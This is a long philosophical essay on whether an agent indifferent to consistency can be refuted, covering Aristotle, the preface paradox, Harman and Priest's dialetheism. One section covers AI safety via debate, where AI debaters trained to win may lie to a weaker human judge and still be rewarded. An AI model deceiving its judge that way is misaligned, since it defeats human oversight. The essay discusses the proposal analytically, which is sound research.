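# Can inconsistency refute an agent that does not care about consistency?

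## What does it mean to refute someone by contradiction?

To refute someone by contradiction is to show that the claims they hold cannot all be true together. Greek mathematicians proved theorems this way, Socrates used it to defend himself in court, and people still use it in everyday arguments. It ordinarily works because a person caught in a contradiction feels obliged to take something back. But the argument shows only that the claims conflict, and someone who does not mind being inconsistent could grant every step and change nothing. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what one can do with such an opponent. The question gained practical importance in 2018, when researchers proposed supervising advanced AI systems by having them argue against each other before a less capable judge. Training would reward those systems for winning, which would not necessarily make them care about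 contradicting themselves.

### Contradictions and inconsistent sets

A contradiction is a pair of statements, one of which affirms exactly what the other denies, such as "she is sitting" and "she is not sitting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) follows Aristotle in distinguishing such pairs from contraries, like "he is happy" and "he is sad", which cannot both be true but can both be false, since he may be neither. On the classical view, exactly one of two contradictory statements is true. The law of non-contradiction, which Aristotle called the firmest of all principles, is the narrower claim that they are never both true.

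Few people assert a contradiction outright. More often they say several things that look harmless one by one. Suppose that Nora says:

- Every promise must be kept.
- I promised to go.
- I need not go.

None of these sentences is the negation of another, and any two of them could be true together. If some promises lapse, Nora may have promised and still be free to stay at home. If she never promised, she may be free to stay at home even though promises bind. But the three form an inconsistent set, which means that they cannot all be true together. The first two entail "I must go", which is the contradictory of "I need not go". ("I must not go" would be a contrary of "I must go", because both would be false if the choice were hers.) The historian of ancient philosophy Luca Castagnoli, in *«Everything is True», «Everything is False»*, calls this kind of contradiction implicit, and his example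 has almost the same form: if it is day, it is light; it is day; it is not light.

Nora's three claims make up her position. A position is the set of claims, and sometimes aims, that an agent puts forward or is committed to.

Reductio ad absurdum, the usual way of turning an inconsistency into an argument, rejects an assumption because something absurd follows from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum* distinguishes a strict sense, in which the absurdity is a self-contradiction, from looser ones in which it is a plain falsehood or merely something ridiculous ("if that is true, then pigs can fly"). The strict form needs both an assumption to attack and a stock of facts already taken as established. The proof that a nonzero number cannot be divided by zero is an example. If *x* is not zero and *x* divided by zero is some definite number *Q*, then *x* equals zero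 times *Q*, which is zero. This contradicts the supposition that *x* is not zero. The rules of multiplication are the established facts here, so we reject the assumption that *Q* exists and keep the rules.

In Nora's case, it is less clear which claims are settled, and the inconsistency alone does not show which one to reject. If she and her friend Tom both treat the first two claims as settled, a reductio refutes "I need not go", but if they treat the last two as settled, the same reasoning refutes the principle about promises.

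### The norm of consistency

Logic establishes that the three claims cannot all be true, but the further claim that Nora should therefore give one up rests on the norm of consistency, the standard that one should not hold or assert claims that cannot all be true. For belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* states it as the principle that an agent ought to avoid having logically inconsistent beliefs. It makes a parallel point about assertion. People offer their assertions to others as evidence, and if the assertions are inconsistent, at least one is false, so the set as a whole is no use as evidence.

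The philosopher Gilbert Harman stressed the difference between the logical fact and the norm, arguing that logic studies relations among propositions and contains no instructions for changing one's mind. Someone who believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" is not thereby obliged to believe *q*. If *q* is incredible, the sensible response is to drop one of the first two beliefs. Most of Harman's critics accept that some principle is needed to connect logic to belief, and they try to state a more careful one.

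An indifferent agent is one that is not moved to change its position by discovering that the position is inconsistent. If Harman is right about the distance between logic and reasoning, such an agent need not be making any mistake in logic, and it can still follow the derivation about promises.

### Refuting the position, defeating the speaker, persuading the speaker

To "refute" someone can mean several things. Refuting the position means showing that its claims cannot all be true. Defeating the speaker means making the speaker lose, either under the rules of an exchange or in the eyes of a third party. Persuading the speaker means getting the speaker to give up part of the position. In a friendly conversation, all three tend to happen together. Tom points out that Nora's claims conflict, the others at the table agree, and Nora gives up one of the claims. Each of these results can occur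 without the others, though they are easy to mistake for a single result when they happen together.

Tom might lay out the derivation correctly and persuade no one. Nora shrugs, and the others at the table, who find Tom pedantic, take her side. He has still refuted the position, because the quality of the derivation doesn't depend on how people receive it. Something similar happened to Socrates. His accusers charged him with godlessness and also with believing in *daimonia*, which he took to be beings inspired by a god. He asked how a man could believe in god-inspired beings and in no gods. The jury convicted him anyway, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the exchange as an example of a position that destroys itself.

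Now suppose that Nora promised to go on Saturday, and that today is Friday. By "I need not go" she means that she need not go tonight. Her three claims are then consistent. Tom recites them back to her without the days, and everyone at the table laughs. Nora is flustered, cannot think of the answer in time, and loses the argument. She is still rightly sure that she may stay in tonight.

Aristotle called victories of this sort apparent refutations and wrote a treatise about them, *On Sophistical Refutations*. *The Aristotelian elenchus* describes a genuine refutation (*elenchus* in Greek) as a syllogism whose conclusion is the contradictory of the opponent's thesis. Aristotle also required that the argument proceed from what the opponent has granted and contradict the thesis in the same respect, relation, manner and time. For example, two is double one but not double three, so concluding that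 two is both double and not double doesn't refute anyone. Tom's trick fails the requirement about time. He remarked that experts commonly lose to laymen in this way, because they lack the skill to draw the distinction that would save them, or because the audience thinks they said "yes" when they did not.

A person can be persuaded without being shown a contradiction. Suppose Nora plans to skip a dinner, and Tom mentions that the host has cooked for twelve and will be hurt if she stays away. Nora decides to go. Tom has not refuted her, because he did not derive a contradiction from anything she believed.

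Defeat under rules depends on a speaker's commitments. A commitment is a claim that others can hold a speaker to because the speaker asserted or conceded it, whether or not the speaker believes it. Castagnoli insists that an argument from self-refutation may draw only on the thesis itself and on what its proponent has granted or would have to grant. He therefore objects to a proof by the philosopher J. L. Mackie that "nothing is true" refutes itself. Mackie assumed that whenever something is so, it is true that it is so, and no careful supporter of "nothing is true" would concede that. Similarly, if Nora never said that every promise must be kept, and Tom supplies the principle himself, he has found a conflict between her views and his own.

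The ancient arguments that Castagnoli studied seem to have been designed to target an opponent's commitments. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Ancient Self-refutation* (2011), a review of his book of the same name, these arguments aim to defeat an opponent in discussion by showing that he cannot consistently maintain and defend a thesis such as "everything is false", not to show that the thesis is false. Such an argument requires the opponent to have commitments, and somebody, or perhaps only the conventions of the discussion, to hold him to them, but it does not require him to agree that consistency matters. A person who says nothing at all escapes, though Aristotle compared him to a vegetable and thought it ridiculous to argue with him.

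### Four agents who let a contradiction stand

Four people might hold Nora's original position, in which all three claims concern the same day. None of them gives up any of the claims, and an onlooker might call them all indifferent to consistency, but their reasons have little in common.

One of them denies that a contradiction has to be false. Dialetheism, as Grim put it in *What is a Contradiction?* (2004), is the view that there are contradictions both sides of which are true. A dialetheist can accept every step of Tom's derivation except the last, from "this is a contradiction" to "so something here is untrue". But a dialetheist does not have to believe that this particular contradiction is true, and may feel as embarrassed as anyone else about a broken promise.

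Another agent sees the conflict, agrees that the claims cannot all be true, and carries on. This agent is indifferent in the strict sense, and Walt Whitman's lines "Do I contradict myself? / Very well, then, I contradict myself" are the standard expression of the attitude. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could be indifferent to every contradiction. Some, in a tradition that readers trace to Kant and Frege, hold that the laws of logic are to thinking what the rules of chess are to chess. A driver who ignores the traffic code is still driving, but a person who keeps making illegal moves, and is unmoved when others point them out, is no longer playing chess. If logic is like chess in this respect, Whitman can be careless about a good many promises and still be thinking, but an agent who acknowledged no logical standard anywhere would not be thinking at all.

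A third kind of agent cannot see the conflict. This is hard to imagine with only three short claims, but if Nora had made forty promises to different people, each with its own conditions, she might well be unable to tell whether she could keep them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a consequence of someone's beliefs may have no proof shorter than the number of protons in the visible universe, and that an inconsistency can also be beyond any ordinary agent's power to detect. The unaware agent may care a great deal about consistency, but she has not made the discovery that would test whether she does.

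The last kind, the strategic agent, sees the conflict but ignores it because she would lose the argument by admitting it. Aristotle described two such people: the sophist, who gains more from seeming wise than from being wise, and the competitor, who argues to beat a rival. Competitors, he said, try in order of preference to refute an opponent, expose a fallacy, lead him into paradox, make him use bad grammar, or make him repeat himself. Appearing to do any of these serves them as well as doing it. An inconsistency puts pressure on a strategic agent only when someone who decides the outcome notices it and counts it against her.

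These people behave the same way, so one has to change the circumstances to tell them apart. A slower explanation may persuade the unaware agent. A penalty for contradicting oneself may change the strategic agent's behaviour, or at least what she is willing to say aloud. Neither gives Whitman a reason to care about consistency for its own sake, though a large enough penalty might make him careful. One would have to argue about logic with the dialetheist.

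### Why the question arises for AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to check directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, decides which said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to maximise its probability of winning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the purpose as getting advice safely from highly capable AI, with the exchange narrowing to a claim that is easy to verify. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

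Contradiction is one thing that could make lying hard. In an example from *AI safety via debate*, OpenAI's 2018 summary of its debate proposal, two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and that the cat's green eye is at the centre of a certain small rectangle. Bob, who has claimed that it shows a dog, has to say that the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits his previous ones and every pixel Alice might reveal.

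The reward depends on the judge's verdict, so Alice does not need to persuade Bob, but refuting a debater's position must reliably lead to that debater's defeat. Training debaters to win also seems likely to produce strategic agents, which would drop a contradiction only if keeping it lost them the debate. If so, the pressure towards consistency has to come from the judge, who may fail to provide it. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that no reply would change the judge's mind. That debater could be refuted and still receive the reward.

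The rules of a debate can also supply some of the pressure to be consistent. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels the two players revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other tried to make the judge guess wrong. When the liar could win with any wrong digit and didn't have to name one, the honest player won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it, those figures rose to 88.9% and 85.2%. The players were search procedures with no attitude to consistency, so the improvement came from the rule that fixed the liar's claim. The game also favored honesty in another way, because neither player could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using ordinary language can lie in any sentence.

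## What does a contradiction prove about a position, whoever holds it?

Whether a debater's claims can all be true depends only on the claims, even if the judge and the rules don't penalize contradictions. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, gives the classical definition of an inconsistent set of propositions as one that has no model. In the simplest case, a model is an assignment of "true" or "false" to the basic statements that makes every claim in the set true. One can show that a position is inconsistent by going through the possible assignments and finding a false claim under each.

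Nora's position is small enough to check completely. Her principle that every promise must be kept implies "if I promised to go, I must go". If this weaker claim cannot be true together with her other two claims, neither can the principle, so it is enough to check the weaker one. That leaves two basic statements, that Nora promised to go and that she must go. Each is either true or false, which gives four possible cases.

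| Did Nora promise to go? | Must she go? | "If I promised to go, I must go" | "I promised to go" | "I need not go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | false |
| yes | no | false | true | true |
| no | yes | true | false | false |
| no | no | true | false | true |

Every row of the table contains a false claim, so at least one of the three claims is false. More than one may be false, since one row contains two false claims. This result doesn't depend on who made the claims or how that person feels about them. The three sentences could not all be true even if three strangers had said one each. The classical reasoning assumes that each basic statement is either true or false and never both, which a dialetheist would dispute.

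### Which claim is false?

The table leaves three simple ways out of the contradiction, each of which gives up exactly one claim.

Nora could give up the principle. Perhaps a promise lapses when circumstances change enough, and she made this one before she fell ill. She can then stay home without denying that she promised, but she can no longer hold Tom to his promises just by pointing out that he made them. She has to say when promises lapse and why this one did.

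She could deny that she promised. Perhaps she said "I'll try to come", and the host took it as a firmer commitment than she meant. She can then keep both her principle and her evening, but this depends on what she actually said. If Tom has a message from her reading "I promise I'll be there", she can't defend herself this way.

Or she could accept that she must go. This preserves the principle and the promise but gives up the claim she presumably cared about most.

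In the remaining row, she did not promise but must go anyway. Accepting it means giving up two claims when giving up one would have been enough. It might still describe the facts, for example if she is the only guest with a key to the house.

Choosing how to resolve the contradiction requires further evidence about what Nora said and how promises work, and two people who agree about the logic can disagree about that evidence.

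### Aims and commands

A position may include aims as well as claims, and an aim is neither true nor false. Suppose Nora intends to be at the dinner at eight and also intends to be at home at eight. Johnston mentions planning to be in two places at once as the standard case of incoherent intentions, which the agent cannot all fulfil. The earlier proof also applies here if we replace each intention with the statement that Nora fulfils it. "Nora is at the dinner at eight" and "Nora is at home at eight" cannot both be true, so at least one intention will fail.

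This result does not show that either of Nora's aims is bad, or even that she should stop pursuing both for now. Someone can sensibly apply for two full-time jobs, wanting both and knowing that she can take only one. The problem arises when she has accepted both and has to start work.

Commands are similar, except that whether they conflict may depend on what happens. Suppose a house has two rules, "never open the door after dark" and "always open the door when the bell rings". A guest can obey both unless the bell rings after dark, in which case she has to break one. To prove that nobody can follow both rules, one must therefore show that the bell will ring after dark, whereas Nora's three claims conflict whatever happens. Even that proof would show only that the commands cannot all be followed, since commands are not false. Which one to break is a separate question, as it was with the claims.

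### Implication and changes of belief

So at least one of Nora's claims is false, but logic does not determine what she should do about it. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) defines reasoning as a procedure for revising one's beliefs, which involves dropping old ones as well as adding new ones. He says one reason not to believe what one's beliefs imply is that the conclusion is incredible. Another is that every belief has an unlimited number of consequences, most of them trivial, and a finite mind that tried to store them all would have no room for anything else.

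Harman discusses Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise is an indifferent agent. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if A and B are true then Z is true, but the Tortoise still does not accept Z, and adding more premises does not help. Philosophers have often taken the moral to be that logic must contain rules of inference as well as truths. Harman replies that the Tortoise could accept a rule and still not apply it. The Tortoise lacks any readiness to draw the conclusion, and that readiness has no special connection with logic. Achilles is right from the beginning that Z follows from A and B, but he is wrong to think that restating this as another premise will eventually make the Tortoise accept Z.

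Harman thinks there are exceptions even to the rule "Avoid inconsistency!", which is the least we might expect logic to require of belief. A person may discover an inconsistency in her beliefs but see no easy way to fix it, or have no time to work out the best fix. Harman says she should then, at least sometimes, tolerate the inconsistency and try to isolate it from her other beliefs. He recommends this to most people faced with a logical paradox. On his account, reasoning aims both to make one's view coherent and to change it no more than necessary, and removing an inconsistency sometimes means giving up too much.

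Harman still held that, other things being equal, one should not go on believing things one knows cannot all be true, and he added that this seems to apply just as well when the impossibility is physical or chemical. He felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special role in reasoning, but he presented his own theory of that role as a failure. His exceptions would not help Nora much, because she has only three short claims to sort out and can probably do it before the taxi comes.

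### The preface paradox

The gap between falsity and unreasonableness is clearer in a much larger position. Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) starts from academic authors' habit of thanking their colleagues and taking responsibility for any remaining errors. Some go further and say that their books do contain errors. The mathematician R. L. Wilder did so in 1952, writing that the errors in his book were there despite his colleagues' wise counsel.

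Suppose that someone writes such a book, makes *n* assertions in it and believes each of them. Readers have found mistakes in all his other books, so he also believes that these *n* assertions are not all true. His *n* + 1 beliefs are jointly inconsistent, and he knows it. Yet in checking each claim and learning from experience, he seems to be doing what a careful person should do.

In the preface, the author says that something in the book *is* wrong, which cannot be true if everything in the book is true. Saying only that one might be mistaken is different. "There is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong" raises puzzles of its own, as Makinson notes, but they come from the word "could".

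The author can reasonably believe each claim in the book and also believe that the book contains an error. Suppose the book contains 100 claims, each 99% likely to be true, and that the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in another. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one error is about 63%. That may be too low to justify belief, but the probability rises with the number of claims. With 459 claims, it exceeds 99%, and the author can be as confident of the preface as of any single claim in the book.

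The independence matters. If the claims were either all true or all false, perhaps because they all came from one archive that is either genuine or forged, the book would be 99% likely to contain no errors, and the author would have no good reason to announce mistakes. In *Dr. Truthlove*, Easwaran (2015) works out what 99% confidence in each claim guarantees without any assumption about how the claims are related. It guarantees at least 98% confidence in two claims together, at least 97% in three, and nothing for 100. That limit is reached in the opposite case, where no two claims can be false together. An example is a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, in which each ticket is 99% likely to lose but it is certain that one will win.

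A real book falls somewhere between these cases, and nobody knows exactly where. But the author doesn't need the multiplication to justify the preface. In Easwaran's version, Dr. Truthlove knows that every earlier book on her subject turned out to contain false claims despite its writer's best efforts, which is direct evidence about her book as a whole. Easwaran also points out a benefit of Dr. Truthlove's position. Either the claim in the preface is true or everything in the body is, so she can be sure of at least one true belief as well as at least one false one.

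Makinson's tentative solution was to distinguish whether each belief is rational on its own from whether the beliefs are rational taken together. He argued that the example shows the author's beliefs to be rational individually, and that it seems paradoxical because we mistake this for their being rational together. He admitted the unwelcome implication that the author's position as a whole is not rational, and that the author would have to change it to have a rational set of beliefs. It is hard to see what the author should change, since he has no more reason to withdraw one sentence of the book than another, and if he withdraws the preface he ignores his own record. Makinson later conceded more. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he counts the possibility of rational inconsistent belief among the lessons of these examples.

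### Reasonable beliefs that cannot all be true

Several philosophers now hold that an inconsistent set of beliefs can be rational. David Christensen has defended this view of the preface paradox, as have Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. In his slides *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, which include joint work with Easwaran, Fitelson describes the lottery and preface paradoxes as conflicts between the demand that a person's beliefs be consistent and the demand that they follow the evidence. In these cases the evidence supports every member of an inconsistent set, and Fitelson suggests that the demand for consistency is too strong.

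Even a small set of claims can be inconsistent when each claim is probable. Littlejohn (2024) uses the roll of a die. For each of the six numbers, the die probably did not land on it, but it certainly landed on one of them. These seven claims are each at least 83% likely, yet they cannot all be true. Easwaran uses only three equally likely situations. For each situation, the claim that it is not the actual one has a probability of two thirds. An agent who believes anything more than 60% likely will believe all three claims, though one of them must be false. Easwaran counts these beliefs as coherent because no other set of beliefs would have at least as good a balance of truths against falsehoods in every situation and a better balance in at least one.

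Some philosophers resist by keeping consistency as a requirement, which seems to commit them to saying that the author should not believe some of the well-supported sentences in his own book. Fitelson thinks such approaches have implausible consequences about what the evidence supports. Others give up on all-or-nothing belief and speak only of degrees of confidence. An author can be 99% confident of each claim and 99% confident that the book contains an error without breaking any rule of probability, so the puzzle disappears. Easwaran objects that this solution leaves a lot to explain, including what degrees of confidence are and where the threshold for ordinary belief lies. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, makes the simpler proposal of indexing the author's two claims differently, so that they are no longer inconsistent. If he is right, the author never held an inconsistent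 position, much as Nora's claims were consistent because they concerned different days.

Apart from Jacquette's, these proposals disagree about what the author ought to think, but they agree that the book and the preface cannot both be entirely true. The case for rational inconsistency also does not extend to every contradiction. On Easwaran's account, an agent still cannot rationally believe two claims that exclude each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of believing that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and that she wrote fewer than four. Johnston takes a clearly irrational case from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Carlos has failed his driving test twice and has good evidence that he will fail again. He believes that he will fail, and because the thought is painful, he also believes that he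 will pass.

Even the rule about pairs has hard cases. Johnston discusses a person who has resolved for the fourth time to give up smoking. Her record suggests she will smoke again. But whether she does is up to her, and that seems to give her a different sort of reason to believe she won't. Johnston thinks it is complicated to say which of these she should believe. It is at least not obvious that the smoker is making the same mistake as Carlos.

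### Arguments that need every claim

The author can reasonably keep all 100 claims, but he cannot safely use them all at once. Suppose the book is a history of an epidemic, each claim is the number of deaths in one parish, and the final chapter adds them up. A reader can be 99% confident of the figure for any single parish. But the total is right only if every figure is right, ignoring the small chance that errors cancel out. If the claims are independent, as assumed earlier, the total is only about 37% likely to be correct, so the author should not believe it if he believes his preface.

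Logicians usually assume that anyone who accepts two conclusions may join them with "and" and accept the result. Makinson's later paper treats this rule as unreliable when the conclusions are uncertain, but partly rehabilitates it as a "lossy" rule. Two claims that are each 99% likely are at least 98% likely to both be true, but a hundred such claims may have no chance of all being true.

If the argument also uses the preface, it fails altogether, because its premises then include the whole inconsistent set and at least one of them must be false. Johnston notes that in classical logic one can prove anything from such a set, so a derivation that needs all of it gives no support to its conclusion. This is true even if each premise is reasonable and the arguer doesn't mind the inconsistency. Someone who objects to a contradiction can more usefully check whether the speaker's conclusion depends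 on all the conflicting claims together, or only on some that are consistent with one another, than criticize the speaker's attitude.

### How much doubt does a contradiction create?

The same reasoning limits how likely the claims in an inconsistent position can be. If *n* claims cannot all be true, at most *n* − 1 of them are true in any possible situation. The probabilities of the claims add up to the expected number of true claims, so they cannot add up to more than *n* − 1. Equivalently, the probabilities that each claim is false must add up to at least 1.

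When two claims conflict, at least one is no more than 50% likely to be true. With three, that limit rises to 67%. With the 101 claims of the book and its preface, it is about 99%, which is why the author can stay confident of almost everything he wrote. A contradiction proves that something in a position is false, whether the position is large or small, but in a large one the doubt may be spread over so many claims that each is still very likely to be true.

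Nora's position has only three claims, and they can't all be true, so evidence for two of them counts against the third. Suppose Tom finds her message to the host and argues well for the principle about promises, so that the promise and the principle are each 95% likely. Their probabilities of being false add up to 0.1, and the total for all three claims must be at least 1, so "I need not go" can be at most 10% likely. If the principle and the promise were certain, "I need not go" would be false, and Tom would have the reductio he wanted. Nora may still insist that she is sure of all three claims, and Tom can't use the contradiction to stop her, but no evidence could make all three as likely as she says they are.

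## Can someone who accepts contradictions be refuted by one?

The limit on how likely Nora's three claims can be depends on the assumption that they cannot all be true, which a dialetheist disputes. That assumption rests on the law of non-contradiction, the principle that the same attribute cannot belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. If Tom could prove the law to someone who denied it, he could then point out the contradiction. But Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, holds that nobody can prove it, because a proof has to start from something more basic than its conclusion, and he thinks nothing is more basic than this law. Nor can people prove everything, since each proof would need another before it, without end. Aristotle attributes the demand for a proof to a lack of education.

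As Lear explains in *Proof by refutation*, Heraclitus seemed to deny the law of non-contradiction, and Aristotle's own doctrine prevented him from proving it directly. His solution was to refute the denier instead. In a refutation the opponent supplies the premise, so the opponent cannot complain that Aristotle has assumed what he was supposed to prove.

### Signifying one thing

Aristotle asks very little of the opponent. He doesn't ask him to say that something is so or is not so, because that might already assume the law. He asks him only to say something that has a meaning, both for himself and for someone else. A single word is enough, and Aristotle's example is "man". The argument then goes roughly like this:

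1. The word means something definite. It may have several meanings, provided that their number is limited, since we could then give each meaning a word of its own. If it had infinitely many, it would have none, and nobody could reason with it.
2. Take one of its meanings, say "two-footed animal". (Any other definition would do as well.)
3. Anything that is a man in this sense must be a two-footed animal, because that is what the word means.
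4. If it must be a two-footed animal, it cannot fail to be one.
5. So the same thing cannot be a man and, at the same time, not be a man.

The opponent might reply that "man" and "not-man" are like "man" and "white", two descriptions that fit the same thing. Aristotle answers that descriptions can fit the same thing without having the same meaning. Otherwise "white", "musical" and "man" would all mean the same, since one person can be all three, and in the end everything would be one thing.

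The opponent might also answer both yes and no to every question. Asked whether something is a man, he says that it is and that it is not. Aristotle objects that he has not answered the question. The man is no doubt also white and large, and has countless other attributes, so the opponent should list either all of them or none. Aristotle thinks that someone who keeps answering "yes and no" to everything has said nothing.

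Aristotle can't begin to refute an opponent who says nothing at all, because the opponent gives him no premise. He compares such a person to a vegetable. The comparison doesn't show that the silent person is wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* finds a serious point in it. Someone who won't grant that anything has a definite nature can't explain why he isn't a vegetable. Aristotle adds that such people still walk to Megara when they think they should, and don't walk into wells on the way. He concludes that they judge some things to be better than others, whatever they say or refuse to say.

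Aristotle did not recommend this treatment for everyone who denied the law. Some people denied it out of honest puzzlement. They saw opposites emerge from the same thing and inferred that both must have been in it all along. Aristotle thought he could persuade them by explaining that a thing can potentially be both of two opposites but can actually be only one of them. Others denied the law for the sake of argument, and one could only refute the words they used. But nobody can satisfy an opponent who asks to be compelled by argument and also asks for permission to contradict himself.

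### How much the refutation establishes

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz criticized these arguments in 1910. He separated three principles that Aristotle often runs together, one about things, one about statements and one about beliefs. He thought that whether anyone can believe a contradiction was a question for psychology, and that Aristotle had no observations to settle it. Łukasiewicz also objected that the refutation proves too little. It defeats a person who holds that everything is both so and not so, which shows only that something is free of contradiction. As JC Beall notes in the introduction to *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (2004), edited by Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb, Łukasiewicz still concluded that Aristotle was right to insist on the law. He thought its value was practical and ethical, because without it a person falsely accused of murder could not prove his innocence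 in court.

The complaint that Aristotle proves too little is a good one, because "every contradiction is true" and "no contradiction is true" are contraries. Both can be false, so refuting one does not establish the other. Krabbe (1990), in *Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies*, reports a finer scale of views from Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom. Someone with the mildest view accepts that a statement and its negation could each be true in the same possible world, but not that their conjunction could be true there. Someone with the next view accepts that the conjunction could be true for some statements, and someone with the third accepts this for every statement. The boldest view is that every statement whatever could be true. Rescher and Brandom accept only the mildest. Aristotle's argument threatens people who accept every contradiction, but a dialetheist usually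 accepts only a few.

A dialetheist can also resist step 4. She may agree that a man must be a two-footed animal, and even that it is not the case that he isn't one. She may then add that in some peculiar case he also isn't one. Telling her that she can't add this assumes the law of non-contradiction. It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond words like "man", which we use to say what a thing is, to words like "pale", which we use only to describe it.

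Some modern readers defend Aristotle by comparing his refutation to a transcendental argument of the kind Kant made famous, which starts from something people do and asks what must be true for them to do it. On this reading, Aristotle is pointing out that his opponent already relies on the law of non-contradiction whenever she uses a word to pick out one kind of thing rather than another, not deriving the law from a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this explains how one can refute a person who doesn't care about being inconsistent. Aristotle needs only one non-contradictory commitment from her, and she provides it by meaning something. Readers still disagree about whether this shows that the law is true or only that nobody can disbelieve it. A dialetheist can also agree that her word "man" must usually exclude something, while denying that every sentence must exclude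 its negation.

### From one contradiction to everything

If accepting one contradiction committed a person to all the others, the dialetheist would be in the same trouble as the man who says "yes and no" to everything. In standard modern logic it does. Logicians call this principle explosion, and it has a short derivation:

1. Nora promised to go. (Assumption)
2. Nora did not promise to go. (Assumption)
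3. Either Nora promised to go or the moon is cheese. (From 1, since an "or" statement is true if either part is)
4. The moon is cheese. (From 3 and 2, since 2 rules out the first part of 3)

Nothing here depends on the moon, and any other sentence could take its place.

Graham Priest, the best-known defender of dialetheism, gives a short history of the principle of explosion in his 1998 essay *What's So Bad About Contradictions?*. The earliest supporter he knows of is William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris. Medieval logicians disagreed about explosion, and it became standard only after Boole, Frege and others developed a new account of negation in the nineteenth century. It was not part of Aristotle's logic. "Some men are mortals" and "no mortals are men" contradict each other, but in his system they do not entail that all men are men. So one can believe in the law of non-contradiction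 without believing in explosion, and Aristotle apparently did.

The dialetheist objects to line 4. The step from "A or C" and "not A" to "C" is called disjunctive syllogism, and people use it all the time. If the keys are in the car or on the table, and they aren't in the car, they are on the table. But suppose Nora both promised and did not promise. Then line 3 is true because its first part is true, even though line 2 is also true. Line 2 would rule out that first part only if the two could not both be true, which is the point in dispute.

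### A logic in which the reductio fails

The Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", gives dialetheists a reason to want such a logic. If it is true, then it is as it describes itself, so it is not true. If it is not true, then it is as it describes itself, so it is true. It therefore seems to be both true and not true. Philosophers have looked for a consistent solution for over two thousand years, but Priest thinks the simplest theory of truth is one that includes this contradiction.

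He needs a logic in which the Liar can be both true and false without making the moon cheese. Priest (1979), in *The logic of paradox*, introduced one, and logicians call it LP. Classical logic makes every sentence either true or false. LP adds the possibility that a sentence is both. The rules for "not" and "and" look the same as before:

- "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- "A and B" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.

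An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. "True" here includes sentences that are false as well.

Let B be the Liar, and suppose it is both true and false. Let A be an ordinary, unrelated truth, such as that Tom had soup for lunch.

| Sentence | Value | Is it at least true? |
|---|---|---|
| B | true and false | yes |
| not-B | true and false | yes |
| B and not-B | true and false | yes |
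| A | true only | yes |
| not-A | false only | no |

Someone who wants to refute A might argue as follows. You accept both B and not-B. Suppose A is also true. We can then derive the contradiction "B and not-B", so we should reject the supposition and conclude that Tom did not have soup. This reductio is valid in classical logic. It is not valid in LP, because the table describes a case in which the premises B, not-B and A are all true but the conclusion, not-A, is not. Explosion fails for the same reason. This is surely an improvement here, since the Liar is no reason to doubt that Tom had soup.

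However, a logic can give up explosion and still keep this kind of reductio. In minimal logic, a contradiction does not prove every sentence, but it does prove the negation of every sentence, so "Tom did not have soup" would still follow. Krabbe mentions rules of dialogue modelled on minimal logic under which a speaker can hold P and not-P without losing the argument. So what either side can do with a contradiction depends on which logic they share.

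LP keeps a limited form of reductio. If A leads to a contradiction without other premises, then not-A is at least true in every case. But even a successful reductio may not achieve what Tom wants, because it gives the dialetheist a reason to accept not-A while leaving her free to go on accepting A. If she has made Nora's three claims and Tom gets her to agree that she must go, he has given her a new belief without removing her old belief that she need not go.

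Quoting the law of non-contradiction at her doesn't help either. "It is not the case that both A and not-A" is at least true in LP whatever A is, so she can accept every instance of the law and also accept a contradiction. Ross Brady, in another essay in the collection that Priest and colleagues edited, points out that this is odd because a law meant to keep contradictions out produces more of them. Combining a contradiction with the corresponding instance of the law gives a further contradiction, and repeating the step gives another, without end.

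### Improbable contradictions

Priest argues that even if neither reductio nor the law of non-contradiction can make a dialetheist give up a contradiction, it doesn't follow that she can hold whatever she likes. Believing that some contradictions are true gives her no reason to believe any particular one, just as believing that some lottery tickets win gives her no reason to think that hers has.

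He goes further and argues that any given contradiction is improbable before one looks at the details. The plausible examples come from situations people seldom have to think about. One is the Liar, a sentence that refers to itself. Another is the instant when a man walking out of a room is exactly half in and half out. By symmetry, the man is either both in the room and not in it, or neither. But if he is neither, then he is not in the room and also not *not* in it, which is again a contradiction.

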